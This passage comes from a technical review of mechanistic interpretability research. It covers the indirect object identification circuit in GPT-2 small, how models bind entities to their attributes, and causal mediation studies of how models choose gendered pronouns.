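"Direct" here still allows a route through the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues did not investigate in detail. The MLPs matter, since removing all those after the first layer changed the average logit difference to −1.1.

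### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, first finding the heads that affected them directly, then the heads that influenced those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | attend from the second "John" to the first |
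| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | record "John" at the word after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | use that record to point back to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | contribute more when the name movers are absent |

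The model detects the repetition at the second "John" by two routes. In one, duplicate token heads attend directly to the first "John". In the other, previous token heads record at "went" that the preceding word was "John", and induction heads at the second "John" then attend to that record. Induction heads normally help a model continue a repeated sequence by predicting what followed last time, but here their output points to the first "John".

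The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) act at the last token, "to". They attend mainly to the second "John" and use information from that position to change the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John". "Mary" gets 0.59 of the name movers' attention on average. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The negative name movers suppress names just as reliably. Wang and colleagues speculate that they limit the model's loss from overconfidence when it is wrong.

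What does the inhibition signal contain? It could identify the name "John" or the place where "John" first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads from altered sentences. A source that begins "When John and Mary" and keeps "John gave" preserves the repeated name but reverses its position in the opening phrase. Replacing the names with random ones preserves the position but makes the name uninformative. Across six combinations, they could approximate the logit difference as

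$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each variable is 1 if the signal is original and −1 if it is reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name. When the two conflict, the model follows position: with only the position signal reversed, the measured logit difference was −0.99, in favour of "John". Adding a longer opening to the source sentences made no difference, so the signal probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than a fixed place in the text.

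### Testing the circuit

A list of heads with plausible roles may still be wrong or incomplete, so Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for checking it. All three rely on knocking out heads, which means replacing a head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats. In what follows, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F(X)$ is the average logit difference when only the heads in $X$ work normally.

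**Faithfulness** means that the circuit performs like the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference while using 1.1% of the model's pairs of attention head and token position.

**Completeness** requires the two to stay alike when both suffer the same damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

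should be small. This guards against a model with two parallel mechanisms, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only one of them would be faithful, but removing that mechanism would disable the circuit and leave the model working. The circuit did well when $K$ was a random subset or a whole class of heads. A search designed to find the worst subsets, however, produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

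**Minimality** requires every head to make a difference in at least one setting. For example, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24 with all four S-inhibition heads removed, and restoring head 8.10 alone raised it to 1.01. Every head passed, but the weakest changed the logit difference by only about 1% of the model's original value.

The failure on completeness is the most informative of these results. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did. By faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be better, but unlike the full model, it fails as soon as its name movers are removed.

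### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered this resilience when they knocked out all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They ran path patching again on the damaged model and labelled the eight strongest of these replacement heads "backup name movers", using an arbitrary cutoff of 2%. Only four of the eight resemble name movers in the intact model. Two copy both names equally, one favours "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, may explain why the model can compensate, but they did not test this.

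Ablation therefore measures how well the model performs without a head, which can differ greatly from what the head does when it is present. Philosophers of causation have long discussed the same problem. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, use this example to explain a surprising result in GPT-2 small. When they replaced each group's activations with those from a sentence with a different answer, the backups had a larger effect (0.74) than the name movers (0.14). When they also held later heads at their normal values, so that those heads couldn't compensate, the order reversed, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

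The measured effect of head 9.9 depends heavily on the direction of patching. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) restored the head's normal output in a run on a sentence with three unrelated names, which raised the logit difference by 2.58. Disrupting the head in a normal run lowered the difference by only 0.29. Heimersheim and Nanda predicted this pattern for a toy circuit in which either of two heads is enough.

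### Finding heads that matter in combination

As with ALBERT, researchers can test every combination only for small groups of heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tests all 16,384 subsets of a pool of 14 heads, which takes 33.6 million interventions per model.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, reduce the search by starting from heads already known to matter. They remove those heads and then ask which others have become more important:

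$$\text{growth} = \text{effect of removing the head after the name movers} - \text{effect of removing it alone}$$

A dormant backup head has a large effect only once the name movers are removed, whereas an irrelevant head has little effect with or without them. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model can fail to distinguish the two. Their score ranked a known backup above another head with probability 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model.

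They also tested whether the backups cause the recovery. After removing the name movers, they fixed the outputs of the eight known backups at their values from the intact model, so that the backups could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Fixing the eight heads that ranked highest on their score instead lowered it by 0.90, so the original list probably missed some of the heads that compensate.

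Some of the heads labelled as backups may not compensate for the loss of the name movers. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Head 10.2 did grow in importance, from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 switched from hurting the right answer to helping it. The studies removed heads in different ways and used different measures of effect, which may explain part of the disagreement with Gong and colleagues. But "backup" seems to cover several kinds of behaviour, and a head can do the same job as the name movers without doing more of it when they are removed.

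The heads outside the circuit interact with it too. Patching all 144 heads in the model lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from patching only the 26 in the circuit. The other heads favoured the right name when the circuit was intact but the wrong one when it was patched.

JuntaLearner, the method proposed in *Slaying the Hydra*, needs no initial list. It learns which sets of heads have a large joint effect, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. On Llama-3.1-8B it was four to seven times faster than patching heads one at a time. The circuits it found were only slightly better. On a measure of how much a behaviour depends on the selected heads, JuntaLearner with one fixed setting per model averaged 0.65 over three models and five tasks, compared with 0.64 for ranking heads by their individual effects. Interactions between heads distort their individual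 scores, but accounting for these interactions has not so far produced very different circuits.

### Sentences in which both names repeat

If the model follows the proposed procedure and discards repeated names, it should have no name left to output when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model chose the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John a third time instead produced 0.4% errors, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the increase. The model is sensitive to repetition, as the procedure implies, but it still usually answers "Mary".

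Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, followed this up with one extra mention of Mary in some prompts and two in others. They compared the model with the original circuit, and then searched for a new circuit for each type of prompt:

| Mentions of Mary | Model's logit difference | Original circuit | New circuit | Connections in new circuit |
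|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 | 120 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 | 130 |

The original circuit outperformed the full model on sentences that repeat both names, which the circuit should have been unable to solve. This was an artefact of the test, which knocks out every connection outside the circuit. In the original circuit, only the second "John" feeds the heads that detect repetition, so the knockout kept them from detecting that "Mary" was also repeated and left the circuit with only one name to suppress. In the full model, some of the same heads divided their attention about equally between the two repeated names.

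The new circuits are better evidence of how the model works. Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus 10 more connections for each extra "Mary". The added connections carry information about the name's repetition to the same detection heads. These circuits recovered about 77% of the model's logit difference.

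So the model reuses its components but can't be following the simple procedure. How it chooses between two repeated names remains unclear. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even when "Mary" repeats, which would help the model choose "Mary". Name order also matters. With two mentions of Mary, the logit difference was 2.83 when her name came first and 1.20 when John's did. Nainani and colleagues attribute this to previous token head 2.2, which attends more to whichever name came first. That explanation is incomplete, because a stronger record of the first name should lead the circuit to suppress it, yet the model does better when the first name is the right answer.

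Other changes to the task disrupt the circuit more. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the number of people, the syntax, or the use of names, and used an automated method to find a circuit for each version. They then paired related versions and tested each version's circuit on the other, for 21 pairs across three models. Both circuits transferred in only 3 pairs, one did in 14, and neither did in 4. None of the 7 pairs in GPT-2 small transferred both ways. The "circuit for indirect object identification" is therefore better described as a circuit for a set of sentence templates than for the task as a whole. This is consistent with Nainani and colleagues' findings, since two circuits can share their heads and differ in their connections.

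Results are more consistent at a coarser level. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) studied six models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In each model, small subspaces at the repeated name and the final token encoded the choice of name. Keeping only these subspaces preserved the behaviour, and reversing the activations within either one almost always reversed the answer. A single direction at the repeated name was enough to read off the answer but not to control it reliably, much as in Xun's experiments with probes.

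### Is this coreference?

Papers differ on how far the task involves coreference. *Beyond Components* (2025) presents it as a test of whether a model can "resolve coreference between proper names". *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) calls the reasoning "coreference-like" but studies it as "exclusionary logic", which amounts to predicting the name that is not repeated.

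The case for coreference rests on the position signal. When a name recurs within a sentence, both occurrences normally refer to one person. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the dominant signal directs later heads away from a name based on whether it came first or second, so the model doesn't only suppress the string "John". At the second "John", it has built a pointer to an earlier mention, and a coreference system also has to link mentions this way. The model's preference for "Mary" when both names repeat also shows that it does more than count repetitions.

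However, the heads that build the pointer respond to repeated strings of any sort. When Wang and colleagues gave the model sequences of random tokens, duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 still attended to earlier copies. In GPT-2 medium, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that part of the circuit is a general method for copying one item from a list of options. The model may not need to represent people even in the sentences with two repeated names, because it could exclude "John" as the repeated name closest to the end.

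The interventions don't show whether the model tracks the repeated string or the shared referent, because replacing the names with three unrelated ones removes both, just as replacing Mary with Mark changed both gender and identity. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) proposes that the task requires a model of the situation because people can't give things to themselves. The interventions don't test this either. Wang and colleagues kept the verb the same in the base and source sentences, so patching could not show whether the model uses the meaning of "gave".

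Other sentences can test whether the circuit tracks a name's string or its referent. In "When Mary and John went to the store, another John gave a drink to", the first John is a possible recipient. If the circuit suppresses "John" as strongly as before, it is responding to the string. In "When Mary and John went to the store, he gave a drink to", John is the giver but his name occurs only once, so the duplicate token heads would have no earlier copy to detect. If the S-inhibition heads still carried a signal pointing to "John", and patching that signal changed the answer, the model would have to be linking the two mentions by something other than their spelling.

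## Linking entities to their attributes and finding them again

The circuit in GPT-2 small retrieves only a name. In a longer text, linking "he" to John helps a model use facts about John, but only if it has kept them apart from the facts about everyone else. For example, a model that stored only the words "Pete", "jam", "Ann" and "pie" could not answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" It must also represent that Ann goes with pie and Pete with jam, which researchers call binding.

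A model may need binding both to find a pronoun's antecedent and to retrieve the antecedent's attributes. If the text continued "She ordered her favourite", a model would have to link "she" to Ann and then retrieve "pie". In "Pete loves jam and Tom loves pie. The jam had run out, so he left", "he" is probably Pete, but a model can work that out only by identifying who loves jam.

### Binding IDs

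Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models attach the same abstract label, a binding ID, to an entity and its attribute. In their main task, a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and LLaMA-30B must name the city where one of them lives. On their account, the vectors at "Alice" and "France" contain label 0, those at "Bob" and "Thailand" contain label 1, and the model answers a question about Bob by retrieving the country with label 1.

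They also proposed that the label is simply added to the rest of the vector. For a country $a$ with label $k$,

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f_A(a)$ represents the country and $b_A(k)$ the label. A similar formula applies to people. If this is right, an experimenter can isolate the difference between the labels by averaging over many texts and subtracting the mean vector of the first country from that of the second, because the countries themselves average out. Adding the difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should then swap the labels but not the countries, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok.

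Without any intervention, at least 99% of the model's answers matched the text. After a swap of the countries' labels, at most 3% did, and after a swap of the people's labels, at most 1%. Swapping both sets of labels brought the figure back to 97% or more. This result is the most convincing, because two interventions that merely damaged the model would not cancel out. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

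The label is not the word's position in the text. In these models, position enters the computation only when attention compares tokens, so an experimenter can change a vector's apparent position without changing its contents. Swapping the apparent positions of Alice and Bob hardly affected the answers. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, but it favoured the later country regardless of who the question was about.

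Labels also transferred between tasks. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 71% with labels from a task about coloured shapes and 88% with labels from the original task, compared with 33% for guessing. But binding IDs did not explain everything, because in a multiple-choice task another model seemed to store each option's letter directly in the vectors at the option's text.

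### Retrieval by order of appearance

Later studies found that the label largely reflects the order in which the pairs appear. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-7B lists of seven boxes and their contents, such as an apple in Box F, followed by the unfinished sentence "Box F contains the". Using path patching, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that was as accurate as the whole model (66%, compared with 14% for guessing).

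The circuit works in four steps. Heads at the first "F" collect information about its clause, and heads at the second "F" copy that information. Other heads move it to the last token, where a final group uses it to attend directly to "apple", much as the name movers in GPT-2 attend to "Mary". Further interventions showed that the information passed along was the box's place in the list, not its letter or the object inside.

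Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in the middle layers of Llama 2 along which the vectors for the boxes are arranged in order. Moving the first box's vector along this direction made the model choose the contents of later boxes. In one example, the answer changed from "coffee" to "stone" after one step and to "map" after two. The steps did not match the boxes exactly, since a third step gave "map" again and a fourth skipped the next object.

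*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports related evidence from individual heads. It compares prompts that contain the same tokens and ask about the same entity, but place that entity's pair either first or second. Heads at the first stage of retrieval produced similar outputs when the queried pair had the same position in the list, even if the entities differed. The paper takes this as evidence that these heads encode a binding ID rather than the token's identity.

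*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model uses an order label to fetch a word, through a mechanism called a lookback. The model copies the label to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside the payload, which is the information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. Attention then matches the pointer, which forms a query, with the address, which forms a key, and brings the payload forward. This mechanism suits a left-to-right model, which has to store facts before it reaches the question about them.

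One experiment tested this in Llama-3-70B with stories about two characters who fill containers with drinks. In the base story, beer comes first and coffee second, and the right answer is "coffee". The source story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so the right answer is "tea", which comes first. Patching the last token's residual stream from the source story into the base story after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", since by then it had already retrieved the word. Patching between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The vector must have carried something like "the first drink", which is tea in the source story and beer in the base story. Damage from the patch might make the model waver between beer and coffee, but it wouldn't make it choose beer consistently.

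*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes reliance on order as a common finding about binding. But much of the evidence came from texts with only two or three pairs, where a model can succeed by distinguishing first from last.

### One patch, three predictions

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that order was not enough. They proposed that models combine three mechanisms, which differ in what the last token stores just before retrieval:

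- The positional mechanism stores the place of the relevant group in the list, then retrieves whatever stands in that place.
- The lexical mechanism stores the entity named in the question, then retrieves whatever belongs with it.
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, then uses it to find that word in the text.

The reflexive mechanism makes sense because the model processes text from left to right, even though a model with a pointer to the answer has in a sense already found it. Suppose the text includes "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?" The lexical mechanism would need "tea" to be recorded at "Tim", but the model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea". It can instead record Tim at "tea". One step can then retrieve a pointer to Tim from there, and a later step can use the pointer to find the name.

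In an ordinary run, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so we can't distinguish them by the model's answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of inputs to distinguish them. In one pair, the base input is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves, and the answer is "tea". The source input is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Ann loves, and the answer is "pie".

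The experimenter now copies the last token's residual stream from the source run into the base run, at the last layer before retrieval begins. Each mechanism predicts a different result:

| Mechanism | What the source run stored | What it finds in the base text | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | second group | the second group is Joe and jam | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ann belongs with ale | ale |
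| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | "pie" occurs, in Pete's group | pie |

None of these is "tea", so the design also shows when the patch has had no effect.

The prediction for the reflexive mechanism is ambiguous because "pie" is also the right answer to the source question, so the patch may have transferred a finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with source inputs whose answers did not occur in the base text, for instance by making Ann love cod. A patch that carries a finished answer should make the model say "cod", while one that carries a pointer should not, because "cod" is not in the base text. Patching at the usual layer did not produce the new word, but patching one layer later did. The model could therefore give an answer that was absent from the text, which indicates that the vector at the earlier layer contained only a pointer.

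### The middle of the list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine performed two binding tasks, and two of them performed ten tasks. The most detailed results come from the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, with 20 groups of three entities each.

When the source run pointed to the first or last group, the patched model almost always chose its answer by position. In the middle of the list, position determined only about 20% of the answers. Otherwise, the model relied mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, mostly on the lexical mechanism when it came last, and on both when it was in between.

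Position may still influence the other 80% of answers. Many patched runs produced an answer that none of the three mechanisms predicted, and these answers clustered around the place that the positional mechanism indicated. The positional signal seems to be blurred in the middle of a list, where it points to a neighbourhood rather than a single group. The 20% figure also comes from runs in which the experimenter made the mechanisms point to different answers. In ordinary text they point to the same answer, and a blurred positional signal may be enough to support the other two mechanisms.

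The mechanisms also interact. When the lexical and positional signals pointed to nearby groups, the lexical signal strengthened and the positional signal weakened. A nearby reflexive signal suppressed the lexical signal.

To see how well the three mechanisms explain the model's behaviour together, Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined them in a formula. It gives the candidate answer in group $i$ the score

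$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The first term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each add a bonus to one group, and its size can vary with the group. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

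They fitted the weights to average results for 70% of the 8,000 possible combinations of the three groups and tested the formula on half of the rest. The formula scored about 0.95 on a 0-to-1 measure of similarity between probability distributions, which the paper reports as "95% agreement". This means that the predicted probabilities closely resembled the model's average probabilities, not that the formula predicted 95% of individual answers. The score is for Gemma 2 2B on one task, though the trends were similar for Qwen2.5 7B and on other tasks.

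A formula that put all the probability on the group at $i_P$ scored only 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50). Much of that failure came from treating position as exact. The bell curve without the other two mechanisms scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer was in its group. The earlier studies were right that order matters, but positional information is less precise than their short texts suggested.

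Real texts also contain sentences unrelated to the entities. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted such sentences between the groups, the pattern changed little at first. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had weakened, and the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this may explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long inputs. If pronoun interpretation depends on the same signals, models should be especially likely to confuse neighbouring characters who first appear in the middle of a long text.

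### From the subject noun to the final token

In a list, an entity's place is just a number, but in a sentence it may also be a grammatical role. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models bind words to roles such as subject and object. On this account, the vector for a sentence is a sum of products, up to a linear transformation:

$$h = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

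Each $f_i$ represents a word (the filler), and each $r_i$ represents that word's role. Because each filler is multiplied by its role, the sum is different for "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor", even though they contain the same words.

To test whether this structure affects behaviour, they patched activations in pairs of active and passive sentences. The source input was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", whose correct completion is "linguist", and the base input had "actor" in place of "linguist". In OLMo-2-13B, patching changed the prediction from "actor" to "linguist" when applied at the subject noun in the early layers or at the final token in the late layers.

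The beginning and end of this shift were inevitable, as were the early effect of the cue word in ALBERT and the late recovery in the bracket networks. The experiment does show at which layers the information becomes available at the final token, but not how it gets there.

Zhang and McCoy then replaced the ordinary patch with one calculated from their formula by exchanging the filler "linguist" for "actor" in the subject role. The two kinds of patch had almost identical effects across layers and positions, with correlations above 0.999 in all three models tested. This is good evidence that the formula captures the relevant difference between the vectors. But because only the subject changed, it is weak evidence that the models represent roles separately from fillers. A model that stored "linguist as subject" as a single unit would give the same result. Another of their experiments provides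 better evidence, because the formula generalised to combinations of word and role it had not been fitted to.

A model could also answer correctly by discarding the repeated noun, as in indirect object identification, because "student" occurs twice and "linguist" once. To rule out this shortcut, the second sentence would have to repeat both nouns or neither.

### Several facts about one entity

A person in a story usually has more than one attribute, so a single label for each pair is not enough. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied short texts about three entities with up to four attributes each. In one text, Brad comes from Paris, lives in Houston, loves London and dislikes Detroit, while Gary comes from Austin, lives in Berlin, loves Chicago and dislikes Portland.

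They found that the vectors at the attributes form a grid in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. One direction corresponds to the order in which the entities were introduced, and the other to the relation. Houston is in cell (1, 2) because it belongs to the first person and the second relation, and Berlin is in cell (2, 2).

The interventions used analogy questions such as "Brad to Houston, Gary to", where the right answer is "Berlin". On this account, the model takes the relation from "Houston" and the person from "Gary", then looks up the cell for that person and relation. Moving the vector at "Houston" one step along the relation direction should therefore favour "Chicago", the city that Gary loves. Shifts along either the relation or the entity direction raised the logit of the expected answer and lowered that of the original one. Shifting the vectors in random directions had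 little effect on accuracy.

The grid records more than word order. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the attributes of the second and third entities, the relation directions still corresponded to the order in which the relations first appeared. Attributes with similar relations, such as two jobs that someone dislikes, also had similar vectors. On ordinary documents, however, a probe recovered the cells well only if the text resembled the text used to fit it. The main experiments used synthetic texts. Dai and colleagues do not explain how the model assigns an entity its place in the grid.

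### Where pronouns come in

Coreference would matter when an attribute follows a second mention of an entity, because the model has to give the attribute the same entity index as at the first mention. Dai and colleagues tested this with texts that introduce a window, a glass and a keyboard, then mention the window again and add more facts about it. A probe could still recover the correct indices from the new attributes. This suggests that the model treats both mentions of "window" as the same entity, although it could do so by matching the word.

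In another of their tests, the second mention doesn't repeat the noun. A nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, and a later sentence reads "The person living in Canada is female". To connect "female" with the CEO, the model must link this description to the earlier mention. A probe on the vector at "female" identified the right entity in about 94% of cases, even when the text contradicted a stereotype. By their estimate, prompting the same model for the CEO's gender had worked in only about 56% of such cases in earlier work. The model thus represents information that it doesn't reliably use in its answers. However, the word "Canada" appears in both sentences, and reading the index with a probe doesn't show that the model resolved the description that way.

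None of these studies intervenes on a pronoun to test which entity it refers to. The stories that Dai and colleagues used contain pronouns, such as "He has a fondness for London", but in the published samples the pronoun refers to the person already under discussion. So the model could assign London to Brad without interpreting "he", by attaching each new fact to the person introduced most recently.

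The results therefore support only a limited conclusion about coreference. Models can give an entity a label that is independent of its name, which a system for interpreting pronouns would need, but in most of these tasks the model finds that label through a repeated word. "She" doesn't repeat an earlier word that would lead to Ann, so the lexical mechanism can't look up what belongs with "she" until the model has linked the pronoun to someone. Researchers have since described pronoun selection, a different task, as a mixture of mechanisms too.

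A simple extension would use a text in which the pronoun refers to the first of two people: "Ann was born in Paris. Pete was born in Austin. She now lives in Houston." If the vector at "Houston" carried Ann's index, the model could not have attached the fact to the most recently mentioned person. Replacing the vector at "she" with one from the same text with "he" should then make the model link Houston to Pete. Even if it did, the vector at the pronoun might have carried only gender.

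An example with two women would rule out that explanation. Suppose the base input is "Ann loves pie and Sue loves jam. Ann was hungry, so she ordered the", and the source input reverses the order of the two clauses in its first sentence. The experimenter copies the vector at "she" from the source run into the base run. If the vector identifies Ann by her place in the list, which is second in the source, the answer should change from "pie" to "jam". An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because the vector might identify Ann by name, or information about Ann might reach the last token directly from her name in the second sentence rather than through "she".

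## Choosing "he" or "she" from names, nouns and stereotypes

To continue "Mary is nice, isn't" with "she", a model needs only Mary's gender, which English conveys in several ways. A first name usually suggests it. Words like "woman" and "widow" include it in their meaning, which linguists call lexical gender. "Nurse" does not, but most nurses are women, so a model trained on ordinary text may choose "she" for a nurse too. Researchers have intervened on models to find out whether the same components process all these cues. This matters for removing the stereotype about nurses without also removing the link between "widow" and "she".

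### Direct and indirect effects

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed their method from the study of cause and effect in fields like medicine. In the standard example, a drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin (the mediator). For a language model, the treatment is a change to the text, the mediator is a component inside the model, and the outcome is the choice of pronoun.

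In their main example, the text is "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. Dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by that of the one that fits it gives a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rose to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 93$$

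To divide this effect into parts, write $y(w, z)$ for the ratio when the text contains the word $w$ and the mediator has the value it would take if the word were $z$. Then

$$\text{indirect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse}, \text{man})}{y(\text{nurse}, \text{nurse})} - 1, \qquad \text{direct} = \frac{y(\text{man}, \text{nurse})}{y(\text{nurse}, \text{nurse})} - 1$$

and Vig and colleagues average each over many prompts. The indirect effect is activation patching with "nurse" as the base and "man" as the source. The direct effect comes from patching the other way, so that the text has "man" but the component behaves as it did for "nurse".

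In mediation analysis, a "direct" effect includes every route from the text to the output that avoids the chosen component, even routes through dozens of other components. The term is narrower in path patching, where Wang and colleagues used it for a head's influence on the logits that doesn't pass through other heads.

### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

In one of two experiments on GPT-2, Vig and colleagues tested pronoun selection with 17 templates and 169 professions. They altered individual "neurons" (single numbers in the profession word's vector at a given layer). The largest effects came from the word's initial vector and the first layer. Altering the most influential 4% of neurons matched the effect of altering all of them.

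We can infer little from the early peak, for the same reason as with the early effect of the cue word in ALBERT. They also found that altering neurons together had a far larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. In GPT-2 small, the individual effects added up to 4.0, while altering all neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. Part of this difference comes from measuring effects as ratios. If two changes each triple the preference for "he", each has an effect of 2, but together they multiply it by nine and have an effect of 8. On a logarithmic scale, the joint effect in GPT-2 small is only about 4.7.

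The other experiment tested pronoun interpretation, using sentences from the WinoBias dataset that each mention two people. One begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A natural continuation is "was caring" if "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards "was screaming". They used the attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words as mediators.

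Altering ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of altering all of them, and the first six that the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. In one example, head 5.10 attended to the person who fitted the stereotype and head 4.6 to the other. The experiment is relevant to coreference because measuring the indirect effect changes only where the pronoun attends, while the text still contains "she". Any shift in the continuation therefore comes from the pronoun attending more to one person and less to the other.

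But in GPT-2 small, changing the pronoun raised the ratio by only about 12% on average across all prompts. The average was 25% after excluding prompts with a negative effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. In the largest GPT-2 model, the increase across all prompts was 66%. Vig and colleagues suggest that one reason attention did not account for the whole effect is that "he" may make "was caring" less likely regardless of whom it refers to.

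### Later heads for choosing the pronoun

In *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small* (2023), Mathwin, Corlouer and colleagues used unfinished tag questions such as "So Mary is a very good athlete, isn't", which the model should continue with "she". They applied ACDC, an automated form of path patching that tests the connections in a model and discards those it can replace without much loss. The resulting circuit kept 65% of the model's performance with 5% of its pairs of attention head and token position. The 5% is less impressive than it sounds because most words in these sentences have no bearing on the pronoun.

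The source prompts have "That person" in place of the name. They therefore differ from the original prompts in whether they contain a name, as well as in gender, so the circuit probably includes heads that help the model locate the name. Source prompts with a name of the opposite gender would have isolated the components that carry gender.

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) searched the same model for the heads responsible for stereotyped pronouns. Using 5,083 prompts like "The nurse said that", they compared Vig and colleagues' 2020 mediation analysis, ACDC, and their own method, which learns a single mask over all the heads. Five heads ranked in the top ten for all three methods. Most of the heads they found were in the last four layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found the important ones in the middle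 layers.

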